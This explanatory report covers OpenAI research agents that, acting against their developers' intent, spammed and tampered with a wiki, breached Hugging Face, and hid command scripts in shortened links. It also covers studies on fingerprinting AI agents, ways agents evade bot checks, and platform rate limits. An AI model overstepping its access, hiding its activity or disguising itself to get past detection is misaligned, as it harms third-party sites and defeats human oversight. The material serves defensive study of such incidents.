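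OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own in a post on X a day after the report. The post, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full, described the "wiki incident" as one in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say when it had found out. Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks, and the wiki's log suggests that some staff had known since June.

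OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki because of how it classified the event. It had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, and its procedure for those includes telling the victim. It had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developers' intentions. It normally reports such cases in research publications, and it considered this one similar to examples it had already published. But the Hugging Face intrusion fit both categories. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the July intrusion mainly as a security issue and later understood that misaligned strategies had driven it.

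*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls OpenAI's silence about the wiki a cover-up and notes that the company left the wiki out of both its August technical report and a letter to members of Congress. It also quotes Von Arx, who doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. That is hard to establish, because OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki before July, and publicity would have helped only if it had made the company tighten its test environments faster.

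OpenAI conceded in its post that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and promised a framework within weeks. On 16 September it published six reports of misbehaving models and a process for employees to request investigations, according to 辰辰 (2026), in *OpenAI自曝AI“黑历史”，外人却又翻出更多“旧账”*. It later called posts like those on the wiki "agent spam". *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company would notify affected parties on a rolling basis, starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise harmed a site. By the start of October it had informed more than 100 organisations, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Some sites may wait a long time to hear, because the review covers roughly 50 petabytes of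 data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*.

The law gives a site like DSEwiki little help. Nolan found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose the episode. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Even if the code did require a report, it would go to a regulator, and the moderator might never see it.

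### Following the names to other sites

Von Arx and her colleagues had no particular words to search for at first, so they asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to, and worked through its suggestions. After they published their data, other people could search for particular words.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the researcher who later reported agent activity at Hugging Face in May, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names the agents had chosen and the phrases they reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He had results within hours. He belongs to a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers, who say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these sites hold only a handful of posts. The volunteers could read the posts but in most cases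 couldn't trace them to any company.

The agents' tasks can be better evidence than the names. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites in which agents worked on one question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Many models might share a turn of phrase, but unrelated operators are much less likely to give their agents the same narrow question at the same time.

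Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found traces of the agents on a page where Vanderbilt University publishes its web statistics. Agents had requested a single campus news item tens of thousands of times, and the public log had recorded someone's access key and the agents' queries for FBI crime data. Vanderbilt could have noticed this without knowing anything about agents, because few campus news items get that many requests.

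Searching for known names and phrases is biased toward agents that resemble those already found. If another company's agents had different habits, the search would miss them and overstate OpenAI's share of the problem. Huamani and Burke (2026) write in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported agents on American government websites but cautioned that some of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

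The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has far better records than a volunteer with a search engine, but its conclusions were also tentative. It took five months to reach its findings, which it published on 5 October after an investigation that concentrated on OpenAI's agents. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that agents had made unapproved edits and tried unsuccessfully to misuse a note-taking tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation said it "believed" that OpenAI ran the agents, and that their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May.

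### A trail of shortened links

Another team recovered part of the July intrusion from a link shortener, a service that turns long web addresses into short ones. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the investigation began on 11 September, when three people at a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched the public records of services that scan web addresses and came across a dozen odd links. Each contained a fragment of code and a pointer to the next link. Together, the fragments formed a script for exploring Hugging Face's internal network.

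The team then scanned millions of addresses to collect the shortener's links from the period of the attack, and wrote programs to follow the chains. After about two weeks it had reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from almost a million links.

This attribution is firmer than anything on the wiki because the links contained details a prankster could not have known. One chain referred to OpenAI's internal package server. The team told Hugging Face on 21 September, and Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what its own investigation had found. Hugging Face already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list. The links had been public for more than two months, and some contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had revoked those credentials in July, so the late discovery probably did little damage.

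### What platforms can learn from such traces

A model hub holds a lot of text that an agent may have written, including repository names, descriptions and the notes attached to each change. If several seemingly unrelated accounts work on the same unusual question or leave each other messages, the hub has reason to treat them as one client, even when their headers and addresses differ. The hub can also compare public text with its private logs, which Von Arx and her colleagues could not do for OpenAI.

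This evidence builds up slowly. The researchers found DSEwiki three months after the agents' first post there, when the agents had long since left. Classifiers that attribute agents automatically might be faster but make more mistakes. Imitation has also become easier, because anyone has been able to download the agents' names and phrases since 4 September. A post with a server timestamp from May is therefore better evidence than the same words posted in October. A platform could reasonably open an investigation or slow an account down because of one match, but closing a company's account on that basis would be rash.

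### What a site without a security team could have done

The moderator of DSEwiki could have stopped the posts without knowing who was making them. The wiki gets about two edits a year, so the moderator could have closed it to new edits with almost no loss. If that seemed too drastic, a cap on edits across the whole site would have worked better than a cap per name or address, because the agents had thousands of names. Refusing edits from cloud providers' addresses would also have stopped nearly all of the posts. This would have blocked few volunteers, since they rarely edit a wiki from a data centre, but it would block more of the customers of a GPU provider or model hub.

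Saving the logs before deleting anything would also have helped. A volunteer can learn little from addresses and exact times, but a cloud provider can use them to work out which customer held an address at that moment. Public registers usually list an abuse contact alongside the address's holder. For most of these edits the holder was Microsoft, which could have passed a complaint on to its customer even if it wouldn't tell the moderator who the customer was.

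The names also gave the moderator a reason to write to OpenAI directly. Checking the addresses first might have misled the moderator. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists outgoing addresses for products such as its cloud coding agent, but a research agent does not have to use any of them, so the lack of a match would not have ruled out OpenAI. The moderator could also have reported the posts to a national computer emergency team, particularly once the agents began tampering with the site.

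Perhaps none of these people would have answered, but a complaint sent on 2 June, when the moderator first cleaned up, would have reached Microsoft or OpenAI two weeks before the 13,000 edits.

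## Experiments on telling agents from people and from each other

Outsiders traced the wiki posts to OpenAI by hand, long after the agents had left. A platform that wants to throttle an agent needs software that recognises it during the visit. Four research groups tested such software in 2026, and three reported accuracy of 99% or more. They worked with a few agents and at most 56 people, mostly on websites they had built. Their results are good evidence that agents differ from people, but weaker evidence that a platform could act on the differences without harming honest customers.

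### What the four groups did

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria compared seven agents with people in *FP-Agent* (2026). They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and ran each agent on it 1,000 times. Five were commercial products: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 sessions. Scripts on the pages recorded 418 traits of each browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour.

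The group then trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions, each labelled as a person or one of the seven agents, and tested it on assigning those labels to the other 20%. The classifier used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, studied how much information a server can get from a single visit without monitoring behaviour. They tested 12 tools: three simple downloaders such as curl, three programs for scripting a browser, and six agents. Of the 1,383 visits in their data, only 40 were by people, all of them the researchers themselves. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. They excluded the downloaders from this analysis because downloaders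 don't run a page's scripts.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded network traffic and behaviour. They ran six agents, 30 times each, through seven pages designed to bring out differences, including one with a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each. The classifier, Extra Trees, combines the votes of randomised decision trees. In each of 30 rounds, they trained it on 29 runs of each kind and tested it on the remaining one.

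Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a site operator who already knows that a visitor is an agent can also tell which language model controls it. They ran 14 models in the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and no people took part. They then used an XGBoost classifier to try to identify the model from 41 features of its clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes.

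Most of the results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of sessions labelled as a given class that belong to it, and recall is the share of that class's sessions that the classifier finds. F1 is high only if both are high, and a score of 1 means no errors.

| Study | Automated visitors | People | Best result | People wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
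| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents | 56 students, 546 sessions | F1 of 1.00 | None, in about 109 test sessions |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, 6 other tools | The researchers, 40 visits | 99.3% accuracy | Few or none, in about 8 visits per test |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 3 crawlers | 30 | 100% accuracy | None of 30 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models in one harness | None | Average F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task | Not tested |

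### Why agents that share a browser look alike

Every request comes with an IP address, TLS traits and headers. A page's scripts can also collect details from the browser, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores.

Most of the agents in these studies drive Chrome or Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. The browser opens the connection and responds to the scripts, so two agents that use the same browser on the same laptop produce nearly the same responses. On a Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome shared one fingerprint. In the training data for Wang and colleagues' classifier, that fingerprint came mostly from Atlas, so the classifier labelled some Browser Use and Claude for Chrome sessions as Atlas. Its F1 score using browser traits alone was 0.82.

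Kang and colleagues had the same difficulty with network traits. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents they tested sent almost identical traffic. When the classifier used only TLS traits or only headers, it never identified a Gemini run correctly.

Where an agent runs affects how easily it can be identified. A vendor that runs an agent in its own cloud tends to give every copy the same machine. Wang's group and Fayolle's group both recorded 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels for ChatGPT Agent, a combination few people have on their own computers. An agent that runs on the user's computer has the user's IP address and often uses the user's browser. Fayolle's classifier reached 60% accuracy with IP addresses alone, 45% with TLS alone and 81% with both, and it mostly confused the tools that ran locally. It reached 99.3% only with data from the browser.

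IP addresses are of limited use for identifying even cloud agents. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern connected through 35 and 34 different networks, and a reputation service classed only 1% or 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres.

Contradictions between traits are often more useful than any single trait. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that a real browser would not produce, such as headers for an embedded image that indicated no page had requested it. AutoGen, an agent framework from Microsoft, usually identified itself as Edge in one header and as automated Chrome in another. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows shortcut.

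These scores are weaker evidence about recognising people than they appear, because the people in two of the studies used very few computers. Kang's participants worked on a laptop belonging to the researchers, which protected their privacy, and Fayolle's group used two Linux machines. A classifier can identify people in such data by learning to recognise their computers. Kang's group checked for this by removing traits that could reveal the source machine. The overall F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71 for TLS traits and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers. But the TLS score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84, so the laptop had probably helped. Wang's students used their own computers, while the local agents ran on three laboratory machines. Wang's group warns that people and agents could well share fingerprints in practice, although none did in its data.

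### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Agents that use the same browser still differ in how they use it. When a model outputs an instruction to enter a name in a form, the harness converts it into input, and each developer has written this step differently. Scripts on the page can record that input because the browser reports every key press, scroll and pointer movement to them.

The students in Wang and colleagues' study left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, though the gaps varied widely. Skyvern left about 10 milliseconds, Browser Use 5 and Manus 1.4, all with very little variation. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text instead, and Claude for Chrome normally changed a field's contents without pressing any keys. When the researchers told the agents to type instead of pasting, only Claude for Chrome changed its method, typing with gaps of less than a millisecond.

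How an agent scrolls depends on how it reads the page. An agent that reads the page's code can locate a button and jump straight to it, while one that works from screenshots has to scroll a little, look, and scroll again. Most people scrolled for longer and less regularly than the agents, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further on average than the students.

Mouse movement distinguished the agents from people most clearly. A person moves the pointer to a button along a slightly curved path, which produces a stream of position reports. The pointers of all seven agents appeared at the place of the click with no movement in between. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who describe their Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents as moving the mouse between clicks. But they tested different versions of these agents and measured the total distance the pointer covered, which includes sudden jumps.

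Using behaviour alone, Wang's classifier scored 0.999 and Kang's made no mistakes. Part of this success comes from testing on the same pages used for training. When Wang's group trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its behaviour-only score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser traits added, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. In Kang's study, four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened. That habit helps identify an agent on this test site but may not appear elsewhere.

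Behavioural data also takes time to collect. Wang's behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes, by which time most of the agents had finished their task. With browser traits included, it stopped improving after about one minute. Kang's combined classifier passed an F1 score of 0.6 after three requests, almost entirely because of TLS traits and headers. That score might be enough to decide which visitors to watch, but it's far too low to justify blocking anyone.

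### Naming the model behind an agent

Lugoloobi and colleagues could identify the right model much more often than chance. F1 scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The most useful traits involved timing, such as how long a model paused before its first action and how much its pauses varied. More capable models were no easier or harder to identify than weaker ones.

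These scores apply to models in a harness that the classifier was trained on. The group repeated part of the experiment with six models in a second harness, Browser Use. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing would give 0.17. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, gave 0.30 at best. The classifier therefore learns how a certain model behaves in a certain harness on a certain site.

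Models missing from the training data are a harder problem. The group left out each model in turn and tested whether the classifier could recognise it as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen session from an unfamiliar model gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than one from a familiar model. Guessing would give 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, but ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, even though it was one of the easiest to identify when it was in the training data.

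A platform couldn't identify an agent's operator from the name of its model. Lugoloobi's group is more worried that a malicious website could identify a visiting model and choose an attack known to work on it.

### What Cloudflare caught

Wang and colleagues also put their website behind Cloudflare's free plan and switched on its two controls against AI bots. Six of the seven agents completed all three tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's public list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but their agents still finished the tasks.

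The paper compares this result with that of its own classifier, which detected all seven. The comparison favors the classifier, because the group had trained it on thousands of sessions by these same agents on this same site, and it had to choose between only eight possible answers. Cloudflare's free controls are mainly for crawlers and have to work on millions of sites without blocking their visitors. Wang's group didn't test the paid bot management service. Still, the Cloudflare result shows that a small site relying on the free controls would stop few agents other than those that declare themselves.

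Fayolle and colleagues found much the same with a different set of tools. Cloudflare's free bot protection let most of them through, including curl, which identifies itself by name. The researchers suspect this was because their university's addresses had a good reputation. Turnstile, a Cloudflare check that examines the browser in the background, was stricter. It stopped the downloaders, the scripted browsers and ChatGPT Agent, but let through Claude for Chrome, Skyvern, Browser Use and an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Turnstile stopped ChatGPT Agent even though it was the easiest agent to verify, since it was the only one in the study that signed its requests.

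With one of the two Claude models tested, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed every defence in the study, including a puzzle that most other tools failed. But in 20 attempts Claude for Chrome refused to solve that puzzle, citing its safety guidelines. Whether an agent passes a challenge therefore depends partly on its willingness to solve it, and a less scrupulous operator can choose a more willing model.

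### How often an alarm would be right

A platform has to know how many of the sessions it flags come from agents, which depends on both the detector and how common agents are. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1% are run by agents and the rest by people. A detector that catches 95% of agent sessions flags 9,500 of the 10,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of human sessions, it flags 9,900 of the other 990,000. Just under half of the 19,400 flagged sessions are then agents, although the detector seems very accurate when tested on equal numbers of agents and people.

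In general, if agents make up a share p of sessions, the detector catches a share t of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of people, then the share of alarms that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table applies this to the same million sessions, with t fixed at 95%.

| Share of sessions that are agents | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
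| 1% | 2.7% | 9,500 | 26,730 | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The 2.7% in the top row comes from Wang and colleagues' data. Their best classifier wrongly flagged none of about 109 human test sessions, but if the true false-positive rate were 2.7%, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in 20. For the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study, the corresponding rate is 9.5%. Neither study can rule out a rate at which most alarms would be false. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sessions without an error, each by a different person. The students contributed several sessions each, so the real uncertainty is larger than these figures imply.

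The participants in these studies were also fairly similar. Someone who dictates text, fills in forms with a password manager or works through a remote desktop may produce few key presses or an odd screen size. A sample of undergraduates is unlikely to include many people who depend on assistive software, and a rule that treats unusual input as a sign of a machine would be especially likely to misclassify them.

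If a second check on the flagged sessions had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave 9,025 agents and only 99 people flagged. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A person using a remote desktop in a data centre, for example, might have an unusual address, an unusual screen and jerky mouse movements all at once.

Agents may be far more common on a model hub than in this example, which would make alarms about agents more reliable. But a hub's operator accepts most agents and wants to find the few that do harm. If those make up one session in 10,000, more than nine in ten alarms will be false even if the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other sessions.

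### Traffic without a mouse or keyboard

Most of the evidence used in these studies is unavailable when a client connects through a command line or an API. All 468 traits in Wang and colleagues' classifier and all 41 in Lugoloobi and colleagues' came from browser sessions. Without a browser session, the platform has only the client's IP address, TLS traits, headers and timing.

The three crawlers in Kang and colleagues' study are most like such a program, because they ran no scripts and produced no mouse or keyboard events. The classifier identified all three perfectly from TLS traits alone, since each used a different networking library. That result may not carry over to a model hub, where many customers use the same library.

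In Fayolle and colleagues' data, OpenClaw sometimes fetched a page through a Python library instead of its browser, and its TLS fingerprint was then the same as curl's. An agent could therefore have the same fingerprint as a person's ten-year-old download script. Either would stand out on a news site, where most readers use a browser, but both are ordinary traffic on a model hub.

Request timing is still available, but when Kang's classifier used it alone on complete visits, the F1 score for people was only 0.54, the lowest of the ten classes, despite an overall accuracy of 86%. After only the first few requests, the average F1 score for timing was about 0.3. TLS traits worked better, but their score of 0.966 for people implies that the classifier misclassified two of the 30, a false-positive rate of about 7%, even though everyone used the researchers' laptop.

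One kind of evidence available to a hub, the order of a client's actions, resembles the behaviour in these studies. An agent might search for a model, read its description, list the files and then download one, pausing before each step while its own model works out what to do. Lugoloobi's group found that the content of actions, without timing, gave F1 scores of about 0.7 for three models. Hugging Face could look for such patterns by training a classifier on clients that declare themselves as Claude Code or Codex, which would provide labelled examples with almost no effort. None of the four groups tested anything like this. The classifier would learn the habits of declared agents, and undeclared agents may behave differently.

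Platforms could use the browser-based methods more directly on their web pages, especially where people open accounts or create access tokens. Notebook hosts could record the same events as Wang's group, since people type and click in a notebook's editor. But they would have to train a classifier on data from their own users, because people often paste code into notebooks, and the most important trait in Wang's combined classifier was whether the visitor had pasted any text.

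### Agents that change or imitate people

Fingerprinting can fail when agents change. Developers let pointers jump and keystrokes arrive five milliseconds apart because it was convenient, not because language models require it. They could add realistic delays and mouse paths once websites started blocking agents without them. Wang and colleagues expect such an arms race and note that the agents they tested did little to avoid detection. Even without such efforts, ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during their experiment, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months.

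Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two simple ways to disguise which model was running an agent. Adding random delays between actions made a classifier trained on undisguised sessions much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it used. Telling four models to follow the same browsing procedure reduced the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96. The differences between models therefore remained detectable, but retraining used labelled examples of each disguise, which a platform wouldn't have for a new one.

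Fayolle's group found that "stealth" settings often made agents easier to detect, because they changed some traits and left others that no longer matched. Crawl4AI, an open-source agent for collecting web content, reported a notification setting that doesn't exist in real browsers. Browser Use's stealth mode sent its traffic from data centres with a poor reputation, while its normal cloud mode used home connections. Developers could fix these mistakes after reading the paper.

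Kang and colleagues argue that a convincing disguise would be hard to achieve because it has to work in every layer at once, and they consider TLS traits the hardest to fake. They didn't test this. An agent that runs in a person's own Chrome, as Fayolle's local agents did, already has genuine TLS traits, so it only has to disguise its behaviour.

Imitating a person's behaviour slows an agent down in a way that better software can't fix, because people are slow. A 300-character forum post would take about 65 seconds at the students' average speed, including the time each key stays down, compared with about five for Browser Use. An operator with one shopping assistant might accept the delay, but one trying to open thousands of accounts would need many more browsers running at once.

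An honest operator can sign its agent's requests so that platforms don't have to guess. For agents that don't sign, a platform can keep a classifier current if it can run the agents itself. Lugoloobi's group collected its data in about three days, paid $2,890 for the models it reached through APIs, and could retrain the classifier in about three seconds. A large platform could afford to repeat this for every major release of a public product. It couldn't do so for a private harness, which the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face probably used.

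## Hugging Face's rate limits and what they can stop

A platform that can't reliably recognise agents can still limit how fast every client sends requests. Hugging Face applies the same limits to people, scripts and agents, so it only has to count requests. The limits protect its servers from overload, but they probably did little to hinder OpenAI's agents in July, because the agents needed few requests to do serious damage.

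### How many requests the Hub allows

Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* divides requests into three classes. API requests include searching for models and creating repositories. Resolver requests download files, and they have the highest limits because the company has optimised its servers for them. Page requests load the website and come mostly from people. Hugging Face counts each class separately, in five-minute windows.

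| Plan | API requests | File downloads | Web pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No account, per IP address | 500 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Free account | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| PRO account | 2,500 | 12,000 | 400 |
| Team, per member | 3,000 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Enterprise, per member | 6,000 | 50,000 | 600 |
| Enterprise Plus, per member | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Enterprise Plus with higher limits, per member | 100,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |

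These allowances are generous. A free account could make 288,000 API requests and download 1.44 million files a day. Hugging Face reserves the right to change the anonymous and free allowances depending on how well its platform is running.

A client that exceeds its allowance gets a 429 error ("Too Many Requests"). One header gives the number of requests left and the seconds until the window resets, and another gives the total allowance and the length of the window. Since version 1.2.0, Hugging Face's Python library has read the waiting time from the first header, paused for exactly that long and tried again. This helps with agents that would otherwise keep repeating a failed command. An agent that writes its own requests can ignore the header, but its requests will keep failing until the window resets.

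Hugging Face's published limits have barely changed since the July intrusion. It listed the same allowances for anonymous users and for free, PRO and Team accounts in late August as in June. In November 2025, Enterprise Plus organisations qualified for the largest allowance by defining the IP ranges they used. By August 2026, they needed a setting called "Higher Hub Rate Limits" instead. The company's list of repairs after the intrusion doesn't include rate limits, and the newest entries in its *Changelog* in mid-November covered other matters.

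Hugging Face also limits certain actions, including creating repositories, committing changes and posting comments, but it doesn't publish the numbers because they change often. It could have tightened these limits since July without announcing it.

### Fixed windows and token buckets

Hugging Face limits requests in fixed windows. It counts each client's requests, refuses any beyond the allowance, and resets the count every five minutes. This takes little memory, since the server stores only one number per client for each class of request. But a free account can send 1,000 API requests in the last second of one window and another 1,000 in the first second of the next, so the servers can receive 2,000 requests in two seconds without the client exceeding its limit.

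A token bucket gives a platform more control over bursts. The tokens are just permits in a counter and have nothing to do with access tokens. The bucket holds up to b permits and refills at r permits a second. Each request uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty the server refuses further requests or makes them wait. Over t seconds, a client can use at most the b permits that were in the bucket at the start and the rt permits that arrive in the meantime. The maximum number of requests is therefore

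b + rt.

With b = 100 and r = 2 a second, at most 100 + 2 × 300 = 700 requests can pass in five minutes. No more than 100 can pass at once, and over a long period the average can't stay above two a second.

Hugging Face could limit a free account to 1,000 API requests in any five-minute period by using such a bucket with b set to 100 requests and r to 3 requests a second. The largest instant burst would fall from 2,000 requests to 100, while the long-run allowance would fall only from 3.3 requests a second to 3. However, the change would inconvenience clients that work in bursts, as agents tend to. Hugging Face says it chose five-minute windows partly to leave developers room for bursts.

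Some hosts publish a burst limit as well as a long-run limit. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, lets one IP address make 5,000 requests an hour to its catalogue of AI models, plus up to 250 more in a one-minute burst. If DigitalOcean uses a token bucket, the bucket holds 250 tokens (b) and refills at about 1.4 a second (r), so up to 5,250 requests can pass in an hour.

### Which requests count together

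A per-account limit restricts an operator less if the operator can use several accounts, because their allowances add up. In July, OpenAI's agents had credentials for 14 users' accounts. If all 14 were on the free plan, together they could make 14,000 API requests and 70,000 downloads every five minutes. That is more API requests than Hugging Face normally allows a member of an Enterprise Plus organisation.

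An operator needs far fewer accounts to undercut the paid plans. Three free accounts have a larger combined allowance than one PRO account in every class of request. Hugging Face can prevent this only by detecting that the accounts share an operator, which is a separate problem.

Organisations on Hugging Face can also make more requests as they grow, because each member has a separate allowance. Langfuse, a service that records what AI applications do, instead gives each organisation one allowance for each type of request. All the organisation's projects and API keys share these allowances, so creating another key doesn't raise its limits. The drawback is that one faulty script can use up the allowance that a colleague's product depends on.

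A platform can also count requests by network address rather than by account. Docker, which hosts packaged software, does this to prevent abuse of Docker Hub. It allows thousands of requests a minute from each address, whatever plan the user pays for. For IPv6, it counts a block of 2^64 addresses as one client, because a single customer often controls a block that size and could avoid a limit on each address by switching between them.

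Limits per address or network affect innocent people who share it. If 50 people in a laboratory browse Hugging Face through one address without signing in, they can load an average of two pages each every five minutes. Cloud customers also share networks with strangers. One user asked on Hugging Face's forum, in *How does the hub handles http error 429?*, whether limits on another customer's virtual machine could affect theirs. Signing in to Hugging Face should solve this, because the user then gets their account's allowance.

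Signing in doesn't help when the limit applies to the platform itself. GitLab, which hosts code, offers Anthropic's Claude models to its users, who all share GitLab's quota. GitLab's *Elevated count of Claude Opus 4.6 rate limit exceeded errors* (2026) describes an incident in March in which abusive trial accounts and a surge of proxy traffic led to errors for ordinary users. Blocking the main abusive address reduced the errors, but heavy traffic continued from other addresses. A separate cap on each trial account would have reduced the damage, though an operator with enough trial accounts could still have used up the quota.

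### The July campaign measured against the limits

The table compares the average rate of the agents' recovered actions with a free account's limit of 1,000 API requests per five minutes. Each action counts as one request, and all requests count as coming from a single account. The second row covers only the two and a half days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The last row is a hypothetical worst case in which the agents did the busiest day's work in one hour.

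| Period | Actions | Per minute | Per five minutes | Share of a free account's API allowance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole campaign | 17,613 | 2.7 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 11 to 13 July | 12,699 | 3.5 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 11 July, the busiest day | 7,677 | 5.3 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 11 July's actions in a single hour | 7,677 | 128 | 640 | 64% |

On these assumptions, the agents would have stayed within the limit even in the last case. But actions aren't the same as requests, so the number of requests may have been different. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from logs in the container on Modal. It matched them to command-line instructions and to answers submitted to the security test, then compared them with its own platform's logs.

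Some of these actions sent nothing to Hugging Face, especially on 9 July, when the agents were still setting up their base. Others may have sent thousands of requests. On 12 July, for instance, an agent used the container to launch what OpenAI calls a "full dataset scan". At the busiest day's average rate of actions, each action would have had to send about 37 requests to reach one free account's API limit. If the agents had divided the work evenly among 14 accounts, each action would have had to send about 525 to reach the accounts' limits.

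Given this comparison, the limits are unlikely to have held the agents back for long. The agents could still have hit a limit at times if they worked in short bursts or if most of their load fell on one account. Only Hugging Face's request logs could show how many 429 errors they received.

The evidence is better for the public dataset from which the captured servers fetched their commands. If all 41 servers polled it every five seconds, they made 2,460 downloads per five-minute window. Hugging Face allows 3,000 from a single IP address with no account, and about twice the servers' total from a free account. It also might not have applied its public limits to its own servers.

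An unpublished limit on commits could have been a greater obstacle. The servers also uploaded the results of each command to the dataset, and each upload is normally a commit. *HuggingFace caps repository commits at 128 per hour* (2026), a user's notes on a failed upload in August, reports that limit for the free plan. If it applied in July, and all 41 servers used one free account, the agents could have run only about three commands an hour on each server. They could have avoided this by using more accounts or putting several results in one commit. The figure comes from one user, though, and Hugging Face may count commits differently for other accounts.

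A rate limit low enough to block the step that first exposed Hugging Face's secrets would also have stopped people from using the site, because the agent needed only one upload and one request. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agent uploaded a malicious dataset at 04:35 UTC on 11 July. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server processed it and returned credentials.

### Limits on costly requests

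A plain rate limit counts a search that takes a thousandth of a second the same as one that takes ten seconds. A platform can correct this by requiring more permits for requests that take more work to process. In the example with b = 100 and r = 2, suppose one kind of request uses 50 permits. A client could make two of these requests at once and then one every 25 seconds. If it made only one-permit requests, it could still make two a second.

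Crossref, which registers identifiers for academic papers, moved in this direction in July with new limits that depend on the type of request (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). Crossref expected the limits to affect a small number of users who make many complex requests from multiple IP addresses. These users can still multiply their allowance by adding addresses, but each address now allows fewer of the requests that put a heavy load on Crossref's servers.

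Companies that rent out processors have more reason to limit how much computing customers use, because one request can start hours of work. Modular, a different company from Modal, hosts AI models that customers use through an API. It caps both requests and tokens per minute, with tokens here meaning the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a few very long documents can reach the limit as easily as many short questions. The main caps cover a whole organisation, so extra API keys don't raise them. Modular also sets separate limits for each model.

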